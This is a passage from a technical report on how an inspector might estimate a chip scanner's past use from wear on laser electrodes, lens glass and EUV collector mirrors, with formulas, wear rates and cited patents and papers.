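Neither rate is likely to apply to a modern chamber. At 0.05 mm per Gp, an anode that lasted 70 Gp would lose 3.5 mm, a large change if the gap between the electrodes is still about 20 mm. Newer electrodes probably erode several times more slowly, though better designs may also tolerate more erosion. The undercut-electrode application plots the change in electrode height over a set number of pulses, which is the measurement an inspector would want. But it uses arbitrary units, so a reader can compare different places on the electrode but can't work out a rate in millimetres.

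The ends of a conventional electrode erode 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the centre. A newer design removes metal from the back of the electrode at each end, which weakens the discharge there and evens out the erosion. An inspector would have to know which design the electrode was and measure its whole length. On a conventional electrode, a single reading near one end could suggest more than twice the age that a reading at the centre would.

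The energy of each pulse matters as well. *Laser apparatus and method of controlling laser apparatus* explains that makers have predicted electrode life from the total number of pulses, but that this can be inaccurate because wear also depends on how much energy goes into the electrodes. The patent was a response to demand for lasers that can switch between pulse energies of 10 and 20 millijoules. It calculates an electrode's life from the total electrical energy it has received, the area of its discharge surface and a coefficient for its material. If the loss is proportional to the energy, the relationship is

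d = kE / S,

where d is the depth of metal lost, k the coefficient, E the total electrical energy and S the area. An inspector would use it in reverse. If e is the average electrical energy per pulse, the number of pulses is

N = dS / (ke).

An error in any of these quantities produces a similar error in N. The GT63A, for instance, can fire pulses of 10 or 15 millijoules. If the electrical energy rises in proportion, a laser that always ran at 15 millijoules would reach the same wear with a third fewer pulses than one that always ran at 10.

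This may matter less for estimating production than it seems, because the scanner needs fewer of the stronger pulses to deliver the same dose. If wear follows total energy, it could even be a better guide to exposures than a pulse count. But the laser becomes less efficient as the chamber ages, so producing the same amount of light takes more electrical energy and causes more wear.

The coefficient k is probably the least certain quantity. It depends on the alloy, and researchers disagree about whether some common ingredients help. Guo and colleagues cite one researcher who found that cathodes containing more zinc corroded faster, and another who thought that solid compounds of zinc and fluorine might protect the metal. The erosion rate also depends on the state of the surface. Fleurov and colleagues found in experiments that running the laser for a while without fluorine conditioned the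 electrodes and reduced their later erosion. Two chambers with the same pulse count could therefore show different wear if their fabs had treated the electrodes differently.

The makers have the used electrodes and service records needed to determine how much chambers actually vary. They have used such records to build models of chamber ageing. *Training Data Creation Method, Machine Learning Method, Consumable Management Device* (2023), a patent application, describes one such model. Engineers divide the history of each replaced chamber into stages of deterioration, for example ten. They base the stages on the pulse count, the voltage between the electrodes and the gas pressure just after a refill, using whichever indicates the most wear. A neural network learns to recognise the stage from the operating data. The software then combines the network's result with the current pulse count to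 calculate the chamber's remaining life.

An inspector might try to use such a model to estimate the pulse count from the voltage and pressure, but the estimate would be coarse. If a 70 Gp life is divided into ten equal stages, each stage covers 7 Gp, or nearly two months of production at 4 Gp a month. In one version of the method, any voltage or pressure below a set threshold counts as little or no deterioration, so an inspector might identify a chamber near the end of its life from these readings but couldn't distinguish one at 10 Gp from one at 20 Gp. The inspector would also depend on readings from the operator's own laser.

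*The development of a machine learning-based excimer laser performance simulator* (2023) describes a model that forecasts a laser's performance under different maintenance plans. Engineers who plan maintenance have to judge how each consumable part and the laser's settings affect performance, and how they interact. An inspector would face the same difficulty when explaining why one electrode had worn more than another.

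An inspector could probably make a useful estimate with electrodes of the same model, the maker's measurements from chambers with known pulse counts, and a rough idea of the pulse energies. The estimate's error can't be stated until somebody publishes how much wear varies between chambers. Without the maker's data, the uncertainty is likely to be a factor of several, compared with about 5 per cent for the plutonium estimate at Trawsfynydd. Even a rough estimate could expose a crude lie. For example, deeply eroded electrodes would contradict an operator's claim that a scanner had stood idle since its last service, because idle corrosion leaves a fluoride layer but doesn't sputter metal away.

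### Twin chambers and refurbished parts

Many modern lithography lasers have two discharge chambers. The first, the master oscillator, produces a weak pulse with a very narrow range of wavelengths, and the second amplifies it. Every pulse that reaches the scanner has gone through both, so an inspector can estimate the same use separately from each pair of electrodes. If the fab installed both chambers on the same day, the estimates should agree once the inspector has allowed for the different energies. This is a little like comparing boron with titanium in a graphite sample, though the two chambers share gas supplies and service engineers, and a calibration error could affect both estimates.

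A difference in wear between a laser's chambers would not prove tampering, since a service engineer may have had a good reason to replace only one. Cymer tries to replace several parts in one visit to minimize downtime. Where a fab follows that practice, an inspector would find parts of similar age, but a single service would remove most of the record of the laser's recent use.

Refurbishment makes a chamber's history harder to trace. The GT63A uses a "Recycled Chamber Operation System", which Gigaphoton presents as a way to lower running costs, so a chamber that looks newly installed may include parts from an earlier one. In the 2023 application on chamber ageing, replacement includes cleaning a part and putting it back. A refurbished chamber might have new electrodes in an old vessel, or the reverse. Fleurov and colleagues propose an electrode strip that an engineer could replace through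 the chamber's window openings, without changing the rest of the chamber.

An inspector could perhaps examine the older metal instead. Guo and colleagues put smooth copper pieces in the chamber and found that fluorine had penetrated them to a depth of about 50 micrometres. But this corrosion depends on temperature and time spent in fluorine, so at best it would show how long a part had been in service. It would also remain after the part moved to another laser, so the inspector would need serial numbers and refurbishment records to link the wear to a particular laser's pulses.

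### The six tests applied to electrodes

Electrodes fail the test of permanence in place more clearly than any other. At 4 Gp a month, a 40 Gp service interval lasts ten months and a 70 Gp chamber lasts about a year and a half. A scanner that had worked at that pace for ten years would have fired about 480 Gp. Even with the longer life, the chamber installed at inspection would hold evidence of at most 15 per cent of those pulses, and usually much less, because the inspection would usually come partway through the chamber's life.

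The electrode's starting state is easier to establish, because the maker knows its original shape and alloy, and an inspector could get some of this from the used electrode. Guo and colleagues worked out the original composition from areas more than 2 mm outside the discharge zone. The same approach might give the original height if part of the surface had hardly worn, but it would not show whether an engineer had cleaned or reworked the electrode before fitting it.

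An inspector could attribute deep metal loss mainly to discharges, but the fluoride layer also grows when the laser is idle. Fleurov and colleagues expect that a few minutes without fluorine would burn off the layer, and suggest doing this during routine gas changes. They also suggest swapping the electrodes' polarity at least every 100 million pulses, which would remove the layer and even out the usual four-to-one difference in wear between the two electrodes. Metal loss is permanent, but one of their designs raises the electrode on a cam to compensate for erosion, so the gap between the electrodes could look normal after heavy use. The inspector would then have to measure the metal itself.

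No public calibration links electrode wear to output. Nor has anyone published a test in which engineers estimate the pulse counts of used chambers from the electrodes without being told the counts. Cymer or Gigaphoton could easily run such a test, and it would be the closest equivalent to Trawsfynydd.

An outside inspector could measure the electrodes, but it would be inconvenient. Opening the chamber means stopping the laser, removing a toxic gas and exposing the electrodes to air, which alters the fluoride. The best time would be a scheduled service, when engineers take the chamber out anyway and the fab would lose little extra production. An inspector who attended every service could build up a continuous record by measuring each set of electrodes as it came out. That record would start with the first chamber the inspector saw, and could be extended to the years before an agreement only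 if the fab had kept its old electrodes.

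## Lens glass and mirrors that stay in the scanner

The pulses that wear out a laser's electrodes also pass through the scanner's lenses, which fabs don't routinely replace. Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues (1998), in *Testing of Optical Materials for 193-nm Applications*, explain that regularly replacing the imaging optics would make a scanner far more expensive to run, so the lens should last as long as the machine, generally about ten years. Moll (2002), in *Assessing Damage for UV-Laser-Resistant Fused Silica*, gives this lifetime as 100 to 400 billion pulses, compared with about 70 billion for a long-lived discharge chamber.

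### How 193 nm light changes fused silica

A projection lens has 20 to 30 elements, most made of fused silica, a very pure glass of silicon and oxygen. Algots, Steinbrecher and colleagues at Cymer and the scanner maker Nikon describe two ways the light changes the glass's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light.

In compaction, the light's energy lets the molecules rearrange and fill tiny voids left over from manufacture. The glass becomes denser and its refractive index rises. A photon at 193 nm carries 6.4 electronvolts, but freeing an electron in the glass takes about 8.3, according to *193-nm lithographic system lifetimes as limited by UV compaction* (Oldham and Schenker, 1997). The glass therefore has to absorb two photons at once, and the chance of that depends on the square of the light's intensity. Compaction depends on NI²/τ, where N is the number of pulses, I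 the fluence per pulse and τ the pulse length. Spreading the same energy over a pulse twice as long halves this quantity.

Rarefaction is an expansion of the glass that lowers its refractive index. Fused silica contains some hydrogen from its manufacture, and the light appears to make this hydrogen react with the glass to form SiOH groups, which take up more room. A single photon is enough to cause the reaction, so rarefaction depends on the cumulative fluence NI and not on the pulse length. It should level off as the hydrogen runs out. Moll notes that researchers overlooked rarefaction at first because their tests used strong light, under which compaction dominates. A study at Cymer found it, and it matters only at very low fluences like those inside a real lens.

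### Cymer's test station and formula

To measure both effects under realistic conditions, Cymer built a test station around a laser that fired 4,000 pulses a second and emitted a beam from each end. One beam reached the samples with its natural pulse length of about 20 nanoseconds (ns). The other first passed through an optical stretcher, which lengthened its pulses to 40 ns in some tests and 90 ns in others. Mirrors and attenuators divided the light among three lines of six glass samples, placed one behind another. Each sample had eight exposed spots, one for each combination of four fluences and two pulse lengths.

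A camera and power meter checked the beams every 300 million pulses. Every 2.5 billion pulses, the engineers measured the samples with an interferometer, which used a red 633 nm laser to detect tiny differences in the path of light through the glass. They subtracted an image taken before the exposure began and compared each spot with the ring of unexposed glass around it. The station had logged more than 80 billion pulses when Algots and colleagues described it.

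An inspector would have an image from before the exposure only if the lens maker had kept one. If part of a lens element lay outside the beam, the inspector might still be able to compare that unexposed glass with the exposed glass.

Cymer's model adds the two effects. The description by Algots and colleagues corresponds to

δn = −Δn_sat [1 − exp(−NI/D₀)] + k₂(NI²/τ)^b,

where δn is the change in refractive index. The first term is rarefaction, which approaches a maximum of Δn_sat at a rate set by D₀. The second is compaction, which continues to grow, though more and more slowly if b is less than 1. All four coefficients depend on the particular glass.

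For compaction alone, Morton, Sandstrom and Partlo, in *Long life fused silica ultraviolet optical elements*, a Cymer patent, give typical values of 0.145 parts per million (ppm) for k₂ and 0.52 for b. These apply when N is in millions of pulses, I in mJ/cm² and τ in nanoseconds. Takahashi and Hashiguchi, in *Investigation of Compaction and Rarefaction of Fused Silica with ArF Laser Exposure*, tested three glasses for the scanner maker Canon, together with Cymer, at up to 40 Gp. They fitted a simpler formula in which rarefaction does not level off:

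δn = k₁NI + k₂(NI²/τ)^b.

| Glass | Index during the tests | k₁ | k₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fell | −0.182 | 42.1 | 0.667 |
| B | Rose | 0 | 7.64 | 1.00 |
| C | Stayed near balance | −0.110 | 39.0 | 0.667 |

With the same units for N, I and τ, these coefficients appear to give the index change in parts per billion (ppb). The k₂ values for glasses A and C have to be about 42 and 39, since values ten times larger would make the index of glass A rise. The table shows that identical exposures could raise the index of a lens made of one glass and lower that of a lens made of another.

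### Reading a pulse count back from the glass

If only compaction is at work, an inspector can turn the formula round to get

N = (τ/I²) × (δn/k₂)^(1/b).

Suppose the inspector finds that the index has risen by 0.5 ppm where each pulse delivered 0.1 mJ/cm² over 30 ns. Using values from Morton and colleagues, δn/k₂ is 3.45. Raising this to the power 1/0.52 gives 10.8, and multiplying by 30/0.01 gives 32,400 million pulses, or about 32 Gp. The total given in the patent for the same case is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

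This calculation amplifies errors. Because b is about a half, a 10 per cent error in the measured index change becomes an error of about 20 per cent in N. A 10 per cent error in the fluence has a similar effect. The boron calculation for reactor graphite, by contrast, reduced errors.

Past use is harder to infer when both effects are present. For glass C, at a fluence of 0.1 mJ/cm² per pulse and a pulse length of 20 ns, the Canon formula gives an index that first rises slightly, returns to its original value after about 11 Gp, and then falls. An inspector who found no change couldn't tell whether the lens was new or had received 11 Gp, nearly three months of hard production.

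Measuring a second spot would distinguish a used lens from a new one. Compaction increases faster with fluence than rarefaction does, so the two effects can't cancel everywhere in the lens. Where the fluence was 0.2 mJ/cm² per pulse, 11 billion pulses would have raised the index by about 64 ppb, while a new lens would still show no change.

At higher pulse counts, the index may cross its original value again. If rarefaction levels off while compaction continues, as in Cymer's formula, a falling index will eventually turn and rise back through that value. Moll (2003), in *Lifetime Modeling of Laser-Induced Density and Refractive Index Changes in Fused Silica*, describes a late crossing of this kind in Corning's glass and says its position depends on the grade of glass, the exposure, the measuring wavelength, and the sizes of the sample and the beam.

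Measuring two spots is enough only if the inspector knows the coefficients, and measuring more can't fully make up for not knowing them. In Cymer's formula, the pulse count N always appears with an unknown coefficient, either as N/D₀ or as k₂N^b. A lens that had received twice as many pulses, but whose glass had twice the D₀ and a suitably smaller k₂, would show the same pattern at every fluence.

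An inspector might get round this by measuring the lens twice, with a trusted pulse count in between, though nobody seems to have tried it. Compaction slows down as it accumulates, so its rate of growth depends on how much exposure came before. If b is 0.52 and a scanner adds 48 Gp in a year, compaction will grow by about 23 per cent if the lens had already received 100 Gp, but by only 12 per cent if it had received 200. This calculation doesn't need k₂, but it assumes that rarefaction is negligible and that the scanner has the same mix of work throughout.

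Liberman and colleagues compared more than 20 samples of fused silica sold as suitable for lithography and found that densification varied almost tenfold at the exposure expected in ten years. Each sample followed a law of the expected form, but the coefficients differed. If b is a half, a tenfold uncertainty in densification becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in N. Some of these glasses were experimental, and the variation within one commercial grade is probably much smaller. The established ultraviolet grades that Oldham and Schenker tested differed by less than 25 per cent either way.

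The exponent is uncertain too. *Compaction of fused silica under low-fluence/long-term 193-nm irradiation* (Smith, Borrelli and colleagues, 1997) found an exponent of 0.53, while Oldham and Schenker found about 0.7. If a lens showed five times as much compaction as a calibration sample, an exponent of 0.7 would imply ten times the sample's exposure, and 0.53 would imply about twenty times.

In a third effect, the SiH and SiOH groups that form under the light raise the refractive index through their chemistry, apart from any change in density. Moll's 2003 poster shows one damaged spot where the optical path had become shorter when measured with red light at 633 nm but longer at 193 nm, a wavelength at which this chemical effect is stronger. An inspector with an ordinary red interferometer could therefore get the sign of the change at 193 nm wrong.

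The ratio between the changes at 193 nm and at 633 nm is more predictable in some glasses than in others. In one sample described by Kuehn (2016) in *Optical Component Made of Quartz Glass for Use in ArF Excimer Laser*, it rose to about 1.69 during the first 300 million pulses and then stayed nearly constant. Other samples had higher and less stable ratios.

Measuring birefringence, the difference in refractive index between two polarisations of light, would help to separate the effects. Here birefringence comes from stress, which builds up when the exposed glass shrinks or swells against the glass around it. The chemical effect produces no stress. Oldham and Schenker report that the method can detect compaction of a few parts per billion, whereas interferometers in 1997 needed hundreds.

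### What reaches the lens

The mask blocks part of the laser's light before it reaches the lens, so the effect on the glass depends on the mask as well as the number of pulses fired. For the same number of pulses, a mask that lets through twice as much light doubles the fluence in the lens and quadruples NI²/τ. An inspector who assumed the wrong mask could therefore misjudge the number of pulses by a factor of four.

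Compaction also depends on the angle of the illumination, which fabs choose separately for each layer. Some settings concentrate the light in a small part of the lens. Oldham and Schenker modelled an early 193 nm scanner and calculated that compaction would spoil its image after four months with one setting and ten months with a broader one. In their model, halving the width of the beam at a given lens element makes compaction there about seven times as strong.

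For logic chips, Takahashi and Hashiguchi found the largest effect in the gate layer, which forms the switching part of the transistors. That layer uses more concentrated light than others, and its masks are relatively transparent. A scanner used mainly for gate layers would therefore age faster than an identical one used mainly for wiring.

An inspector could avoid the uncertainty about masks by examining the illuminator, the optics that shape the beam before it reaches the mask. Algots and colleagues say that the same changes limit the life of these optics. The illuminator receives light from every pulse, however much of it the mask then blocks, though the fluence on its parts would still vary with the illumination setting.

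The pulse length may also have changed during the scanner's life. If a fab fitted a stretcher that lengthened the pulses from 20 to 90 ns, each later pulse would contribute less than a quarter as much to NI²/τ as an earlier one. Rarefaction would continue at the same rate per unit of fluence, so until it levelled off, it could be the better guide to past use.

Designers try to keep all these changes small. Algots and colleagues propose choosing a different glass for each element so that compaction and rarefaction nearly cancel at the fluence it receives. Takahashi and Hashiguchi calculated that a lens made entirely of glass B would change by less than 5 thousandths of a wavelength, or about 1 nm, over seven years. They assumed 10 Gp a year, of which three quarters would reach the lens. A busy laser of 2017 would have fired those 70 Gp in about a year and a half, so a newer lens would need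 either better glass or gentler light to change as little. An inspector will probably be looking for a change of a few nanometres, spread over more than 20 elements.

### Carbon and oxide on EUV projection mirrors

An EUV scanner's projection mirrors change mostly at the surface. van Kampen (2016), in *EUV optics lifetime*, a set of slides from ASML's research department, explains how residual gases in the vacuum contaminate them. Five atomic layers of carbon reduce a mirror's reflectivity by about 1 per cent. With about ten mirrors in the path, a 1 per cent loss on each reduces the machine's productivity by 10 per cent.

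Carbon comes from traces of hydrocarbons, which settle on the mirror. EUV light, and the electrons it releases from the surface, break these molecules up and leave a layer of carbon. Its thickness C grows at the rate

dC/dt = σFsV,

where F is the flux of EUV photons, s the number of hydrocarbon molecules on each unit of area, V the volume of carbon that each leaves behind, and σ the cross-section for the reaction.

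Carbon thickness follows exposure only where the light is weak and hydrocarbons are plentiful, and a scanner's designers try to keep hydrocarbons out. The light uses up hydrocarbons as it turns them to carbon. Where the light is strong and hydrocarbons are scarce, nearly every molecule that sticks turns to carbon, so growth depends on how fast new molecules arrive, and doubling the light makes no difference. Van Kampen gives a growth rate of about 0.01 nm a day at a very low hydrocarbon pressure, which would add up to about 36 nm over ten years if nothing removed the carbon.

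EUV light splits water vapour on the mirror into reactive fragments, which remove carbon but also oxidise the protective ruthenium cap and can oxidise the layers underneath. Oxidation increases in proportion to the light's intensity, so above a certain level it overtakes carbon growth. A mirror could therefore gather carbon where the light is dim and oxide where it is bright.

ASML runs the scanner with a background of hydrogen gas to limit carbon and oxide on the mirrors. EUV light turns some of the hydrogen into a plasma, which converts carbon into methane and oxide back into metal. Van Kampen reports no EUV-induced oxidation when enough hydrogen is present. Because EUV light both deposits carbon and drives its removal, the amount on a mirror depends mainly on the recent balance between the two processes. An inspector who found a thin carbon layer would therefore learn more about the scanner's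 recent vacuum conditions than about its total exposures.

Cleaning may not remove all the damage. When ASML tried to reverse deep oxidation with atomic hydrogen, residues remained, though such oxidation would be better evidence of a vacuum fault than of heavy use. Radiation can also compact the glass beneath a mirror's reflective layers, as it does in a lens. Hydrogen cleaning at the surface would not reverse this compaction, so it is probably the best candidate for a lasting record in an EUV scanner.

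However, little EUV light reaches the glass. In Van Kampen's diagram of a mirror with 60 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, 74 per cent of the light is reflected and apparently only 0.08 per cent reaches the glass. More light passes through at other wavelengths, so the damage would also depend on how well the light source filters these out. Van Kampen advises protecting the glass from radiation but doesn't say how fast the glass compacts.

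### The six tests applied to permanent optics

Lens glass stays in place much better than electrodes do, though perhaps not perfectly. Oldham and Schenker mention a suggestion that fabs could extend a lens's life by replacing only the last few elements, where the light is most intense. They doubt this would help much, because in one of their cases about half of the damage to the image came from elements further up. Those elements would also preserve a record if a fab replaced the last few. Another suggestion was to make the last elements from calcium fluoride, a crystal that should not compact. Algots and colleagues say that lens makers do use it for some of the smaller elements, which tend to receive the most light, so the most exposed elements may show no compaction.

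The starting state is harder to establish. Morton and colleagues propose compacting the glass with a laser before the lens maker polishes it, so that it changes more slowly in use. In their example, the treatment raises the exposure needed for a further 0.5 ppm of change from 10.8 to about 70 units of NI²/τ. The same reading would then mean about 210 Gp instead of 32. An inspector would need to know whether the glass had been treated, and only the lens maker or its supplier could tell them.

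Liberman and colleagues list other kinds of radiation that densify glass, including X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, but these are unlikely to cause confusion in a fab. Test exposures and calibration pulses, however, do add to the change.

Morton and colleagues say that compaction does not reverse at room temperature, even after ten years on a shelf. An hour at 750 °C removed it completely from one sample, while an hour at 400 °C removed little or none. Lee, Piao and colleagues (2000) found that the damage anneals between 200 and 600 °C, so the threshold may depend on the glass or the length of the treatment. Heating a finished lens this much would probably ruin its coatings or its shape, so erasure is a poor option for an operator who wants to keep using the scanner.

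Ultraviolet light also darkens fused silica slightly, but this is a less reliable record than compaction. The darkening eventually levels off at a value that depends on the fluence per pulse, and the 400 °C treatment that barely affected compaction removed it completely. The buildup of carbon and oxide on EUV mirrors reverses even more easily, during normal operation.

No public calibration links the condition of a used lens to the number of pulses it has received. The Canon tests stopped at 40 Gp, whereas a busy scanner would reach 480 Gp in ten years. Tests with stronger light can imitate a longer exposure, but only if the formula holds across the whole range. Better unpublished data may exist. The Dutch research organisation TNO reports in *Semicon equipment lifetime* (2024) that it has worked with ASML and the lens maker Carl Zeiss for more than 25 years on testing lithography technology,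 including the lifetime of its parts. Its work for clients is confidential, so inspectors would need the companies' permission to use it.

Reaching the glass may be the greatest practical difficulty, because the elements sit in a sealed, precisely aligned assembly, and taking it apart could make an expensive scanner useless. An inspector could instead pass 193 nm light through the whole lens and measure how its wavefront had changed since the factory test. But this would give one combined result for all the elements, which are made of different glasses and have received different fluences. The glass also forms shallow hollows in the lens surfaces as it shrinks. Oldham and Schenker calculated an example in which these hollows cancelled more than 40 per cent of the effect of the higher refractive index.

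The scanner's own adjustments could hide more of the lens wear. Oldham and Schenker left simple defocus out of their estimate of lens life because a scanner can correct it directly. To work out how much the lens had changed, an inspector would need to know every correction the machine was making, and would probably have to get those settings from the operator's software.

Retired scanners would be easier to examine. Engineers could remove the lens elements, measure each one at several points and compare the glass inside the beam with the glass outside it, as Cymer did with its samples. If the pulse-count records were trustworthy, a few of these lenses could provide the missing calibration, as Trawsfynydd did for graphite.

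## Collector mirrors in EUV sources

The collector in an EUV source wears much faster than the optics inside the scanner, which change so little that an inspector would struggle to measure the wear. The collector faces the tin plasma directly and can lose 40 per cent of its reflectivity before the fab replaces it. That loss is harder to convert into a number of pulses than to measure, because most of it comes from tin lying on the mirror, and the source removes some of that tin as it runs.

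### How tin spoils the mirror

The collector is a bowl about 650 mm across. Like the projection mirrors, it is coated with layers of molybdenum and silicon under a thin protective cap. Each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, roughly 7 nm, and reflects only a little of the light, so a good mirror needs 40 to 50 pairs (Panici and Ruzic, 2023, *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*).

When the laser turns a droplet into plasma, the electrons escape first, and the tin ions they leave behind repel one another and fly apart. Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues (2012), in *Advances in EUV light sources*, measured maximum ion energies of 2.5 to 3.5 kiloelectronvolts. Ions this fast can knock atoms out of the coating (sputtering) or lodge in it. Panici and Ruzic consider sputtering the most harmful kind of damage, especially when it removes whole layers. Adding spare layers would not stop the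 reflectivity from falling, because the ions also roughen the surface and mix the layers together.

Most of the tin arrives more slowly. Some settles on the mirror as a film, and a spot reflects almost nothing once the tin on it is more than a few nanometres thick (Böwering and Meier, 2020, *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light*). Tin also collects on the walls of the vessel, where the drive laser can melt it. The collector lies near the bottom of the vessel and faces upwards, so drops a millimetre or more across can fall on it.

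Heat can also make the layers diffuse into one another, and the silicon can oxidize. Both changes would lower the mirror's reflectivity, but a cooling fault or a leak could cause them as easily as heavy use.

### Hydrogen, magnets and cleaning

ASML fills the source vessel with hydrogen at about 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, according to Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*. The gas slows the ions. It also flows away from the collector, carrying much of the tin towards the pumps. Panici and Ruzic describe the effect of the flow with an exponential:

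Γ = Γ₀ exp(−t_D / t_gas).

Here Γ₀ is the original flux of debris, Γ is the flux that still reaches the mirror, t_D is the time the debris takes to diffuse, and t_gas is the time the gas stays in the vessel. Raising t_D/t_gas from 3 to 4 would block nearly two thirds of the tin that still reaches the mirror. Modest changes to the gas settings could therefore greatly change how fast a collector wears.

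Hydrogen also removes tin that has already landed. Light and plasma split some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms, called radicals, which react with the tin:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄.

The product, stannane, is a gas that the pumps can remove. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) describes a net self-cleaning effect as long as tin doesn't arrive too quickly. The reaction can also reverse, since stannane breaks down readily above 100 °C and leaves its tin behind.

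Gigaphoton, which has developed its own EUV source, uses magnets to deflect the ions. In a Japanese test that Panici and Ruzic describe, a 1-tesla field reduced the ion signal from a tin plasma to noise level. However, tin built up on a sensor almost as fast as before, because ions made up only about 1 per cent of the debris and a magnet can't deflect neutral atoms. A magnetic field can therefore protect the mirror's coating from fast ions but does little to keep a tin film from forming on it.

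Cleaning can reverse nearly all the reflectivity loss that a thin film causes. Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, reports that ASML's cleaning tests, which included a collector from the field, restored reflectivity to within 0.8 per cent of its original value. An inspector who measured only reflectivity would mistake such a mirror for a new one.

Thick deposits are much harder to remove. Researchers from the University of Illinois placed tin-coated samples on a heavily contaminated collector at ASML and generated a hydrogen plasma above it. The plasma removed between 1 and 1.5 nm of tin a minute from samples 9 cm from the antenna. When Böwering and Meier dropped molten tin onto silicon wafers, drops about 3 mm wide flattened into splats about 10 mm across, which implies a thickness of roughly a quarter of a millimetre. At 1 nm a minute, a plasma would need nearly six months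 to remove one. Böwering and Meier (2025), in *In-situ Cryogenic Cleaning of Tin-Contaminated EUV Optics*, still describe plasma etching as too slow for thick tin. Hydrogen therefore removes the film that builds up fairly steadily but leaves the splats from drops that land at random.

### Measured rates of loss

Engineers usually give a collector mirror's loss of reflectivity as a percentage per billion pulses (gigapulse, or Gp). In ASML's charts, this is a percentage of the mirror's original reflectivity.

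The earliest collectors in chip makers' fabs wore out quickly. Farrar and colleagues at Cymer report that in early 2011 a collector lost 10 per cent of its reflectivity after only 2 Gp. By October of that year, *Laser Produced Plasma Light-source for EUVL* (Fomenkov, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2011) reported a lifetime in the field above 16 Gp and a plan to reach 30. In 2012, two new protective coatings showed no loss in field sources after 28 and 11 Gp. Those sources delivered only about 20 W, and collectors in more powerful ones did lose reflectivity. In 2016, collectors in the sources for ASML's NXE:3300B, running at 60 to 80 W, lost 0.5 to 0.6 per cent per Gp. Collectors in the field lasted about 80 Gp, or three months. One demonstration for a customer passed 100 Gp, which was probably a best case.

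Gigaphoton's figures come from tests on a pilot source, so they aren't field averages. *High-power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2017) reports losses of 0.5 per cent per Gp with a dummy mirror and 0.4 per cent per Gp with a real collector, both above 100 W. *Challenge of high power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2019) gives a loss rate below 0.4 per cent per Gp over 30 Gp, at about 125 W during bursts.

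ASML's rates then fell as its sources became more powerful. Fomenkov (2019) lists the rates for three successive models but doesn't say whether they are averages or best results. The next dated figure comes second-hand from Chen's forum post *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, which summarises a conference talk in which ASML reported a 10 per cent drop after 200 Gp. Chen doesn't say whether this was typical or which model it applied to, and both the NXE:3400C and the newer NXE:3600D were in use by then. Panici and Ruzic give a similar rate for ASML, 0.04 per cent per Gp, and attribute it to better hydrogen flow and pressure.

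| Source | Setting | Loss per Gp | Pulses for a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrar and colleagues | Cymer source in the field, early 2011 | about 5% | 2 Gp |
| Fomenkov, 2016 | NXE:3300B, 60–80 W | 0.5–0.6% | 17–20 Gp |
| Mizoguchi and colleagues, 2017 | Gigaphoton pilot source, above 100 W | 0.4% | 25 Gp |
| Fomenkov, 2019 | NXE:3350B, 125 W | 0.4% | 25 Gp |
| Fomenkov, 2019 | NXE:3400B, 250 W | 0.15% | 67 Gp |
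| Chen | ASML, model not given, 2021 | 0.05% | 200 Gp |
| Panici and Ruzic | ASML, improved hydrogen flow | 0.04% | 250 Gp |

Searches found no dated wear rate newer than 2021, though ASML may well have presented one. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes a collector with higher reflectivity for the NXE:3600D and specifies the speed of the next model, the NXE:3800E, with a clean collector, but it doesn't give a wear rate for either mirror. Source power has risen a good deal since 2021. Production sources have gone from 250 to 600 W, according to an abstract from the laser maker TRUMPF in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026). ASML has also reached 1,000 W in a demonstration, and *Present and Future of EUV lithography* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) warns that such power makes cleaning harder. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that a wear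 rate from 2021 still applies.

### From lost reflectivity to a pulse count

If a mirror wears at a steady rate r, and its reflectivity has fallen from R₀ to R, the number of pulses is

N = (1 − R/R₀) / r.

Suppose a collector has lost 10 per cent of its original reflectivity. If it loses 0.4 per cent per Gp, it has received 25 Gp; if it loses 0.04 per cent, it has received 250 Gp. At 50,000 pulses a second, or 5.6 hours per Gp, that would take about 6 days of continuous firing in the first case and 58 in the second. An inspector who didn't know the rate of loss couldn't tell which had happened. Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* reports 100,000 pulses a second for the demonstration source, which would halve both times.

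As with a discharge chamber, the installation date alone wouldn't show how many pulses a collector had received. A collector that received 80 billion pulses in three months, as in 2016, averaged about 10,000 pulses a second, or a fifth of the full rate.

The inspector would also need to establish whether a 10 per cent loss of reflectivity is relative or in percentage points. ASML listed its collector's reflectivity as 41 per cent in 2019. If it dropped by 10 percentage points, to 31 per cent, it would have lost nearly a quarter of its original value, and the inspector would infer about two and a half times as many pulses as from a relative loss of 10 per cent.

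Even for a known model, the rate can vary because the film grows by the difference between the tin that arrives and the tin that hydrogen removes. If 100 units of tin arrive every billion pulses and hydrogen removes 90, the film gains 10. If hydrogen removes 95, the film gains 5, and a film of the same thickness represents twice as many pulses.

The effect of power is hard to predict for the same reason. More powerful sources produce more debris but also more radicals, and Panici and Ruzic attribute the fall in ASML's losses per Gp as power rose to the extra radicals. Yet when they estimate the life of a collector in a 500 W source, they assume a loss of 0.08 per cent per Gp, twice the rate they give for ASML's improved hydrogen flow. In 2012, one coating showed no change after 28 Gp, so an inspector could not have used it to tell whether the source had fired 1 Gp or 28.

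Drops falling on the collector also add error to the estimate. A collector 650 mm across has a frontal area of about 330,000 square millimetres, and a splat 10 mm wide covers about 79 square millimetres. About 40 splats would therefore block about 1 per cent of the mirror, equivalent to 25 Gp of ordinary wear at 0.04 per cent per Gp. A few drops can distort the estimate more in sources that control ordinary wear better.

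An image of the collector would help an inspector tell splats from a film, since splats leave dark spots while a film dims larger areas. The inspector could then ignore the spots and use only the dimming from the film. Fomenkov's 2019 slides show such images, made from light that has passed through the focus.

As with a lens, the inspector could also take two readings of the mirror, get a trusted count of the pulses between them, and extrapolate back to the day the fab installed it. The result would be reliable only if the fab had kept the same power and gas settings throughout and hadn't cleaned the mirror.

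### What a laboratory could find in the coating

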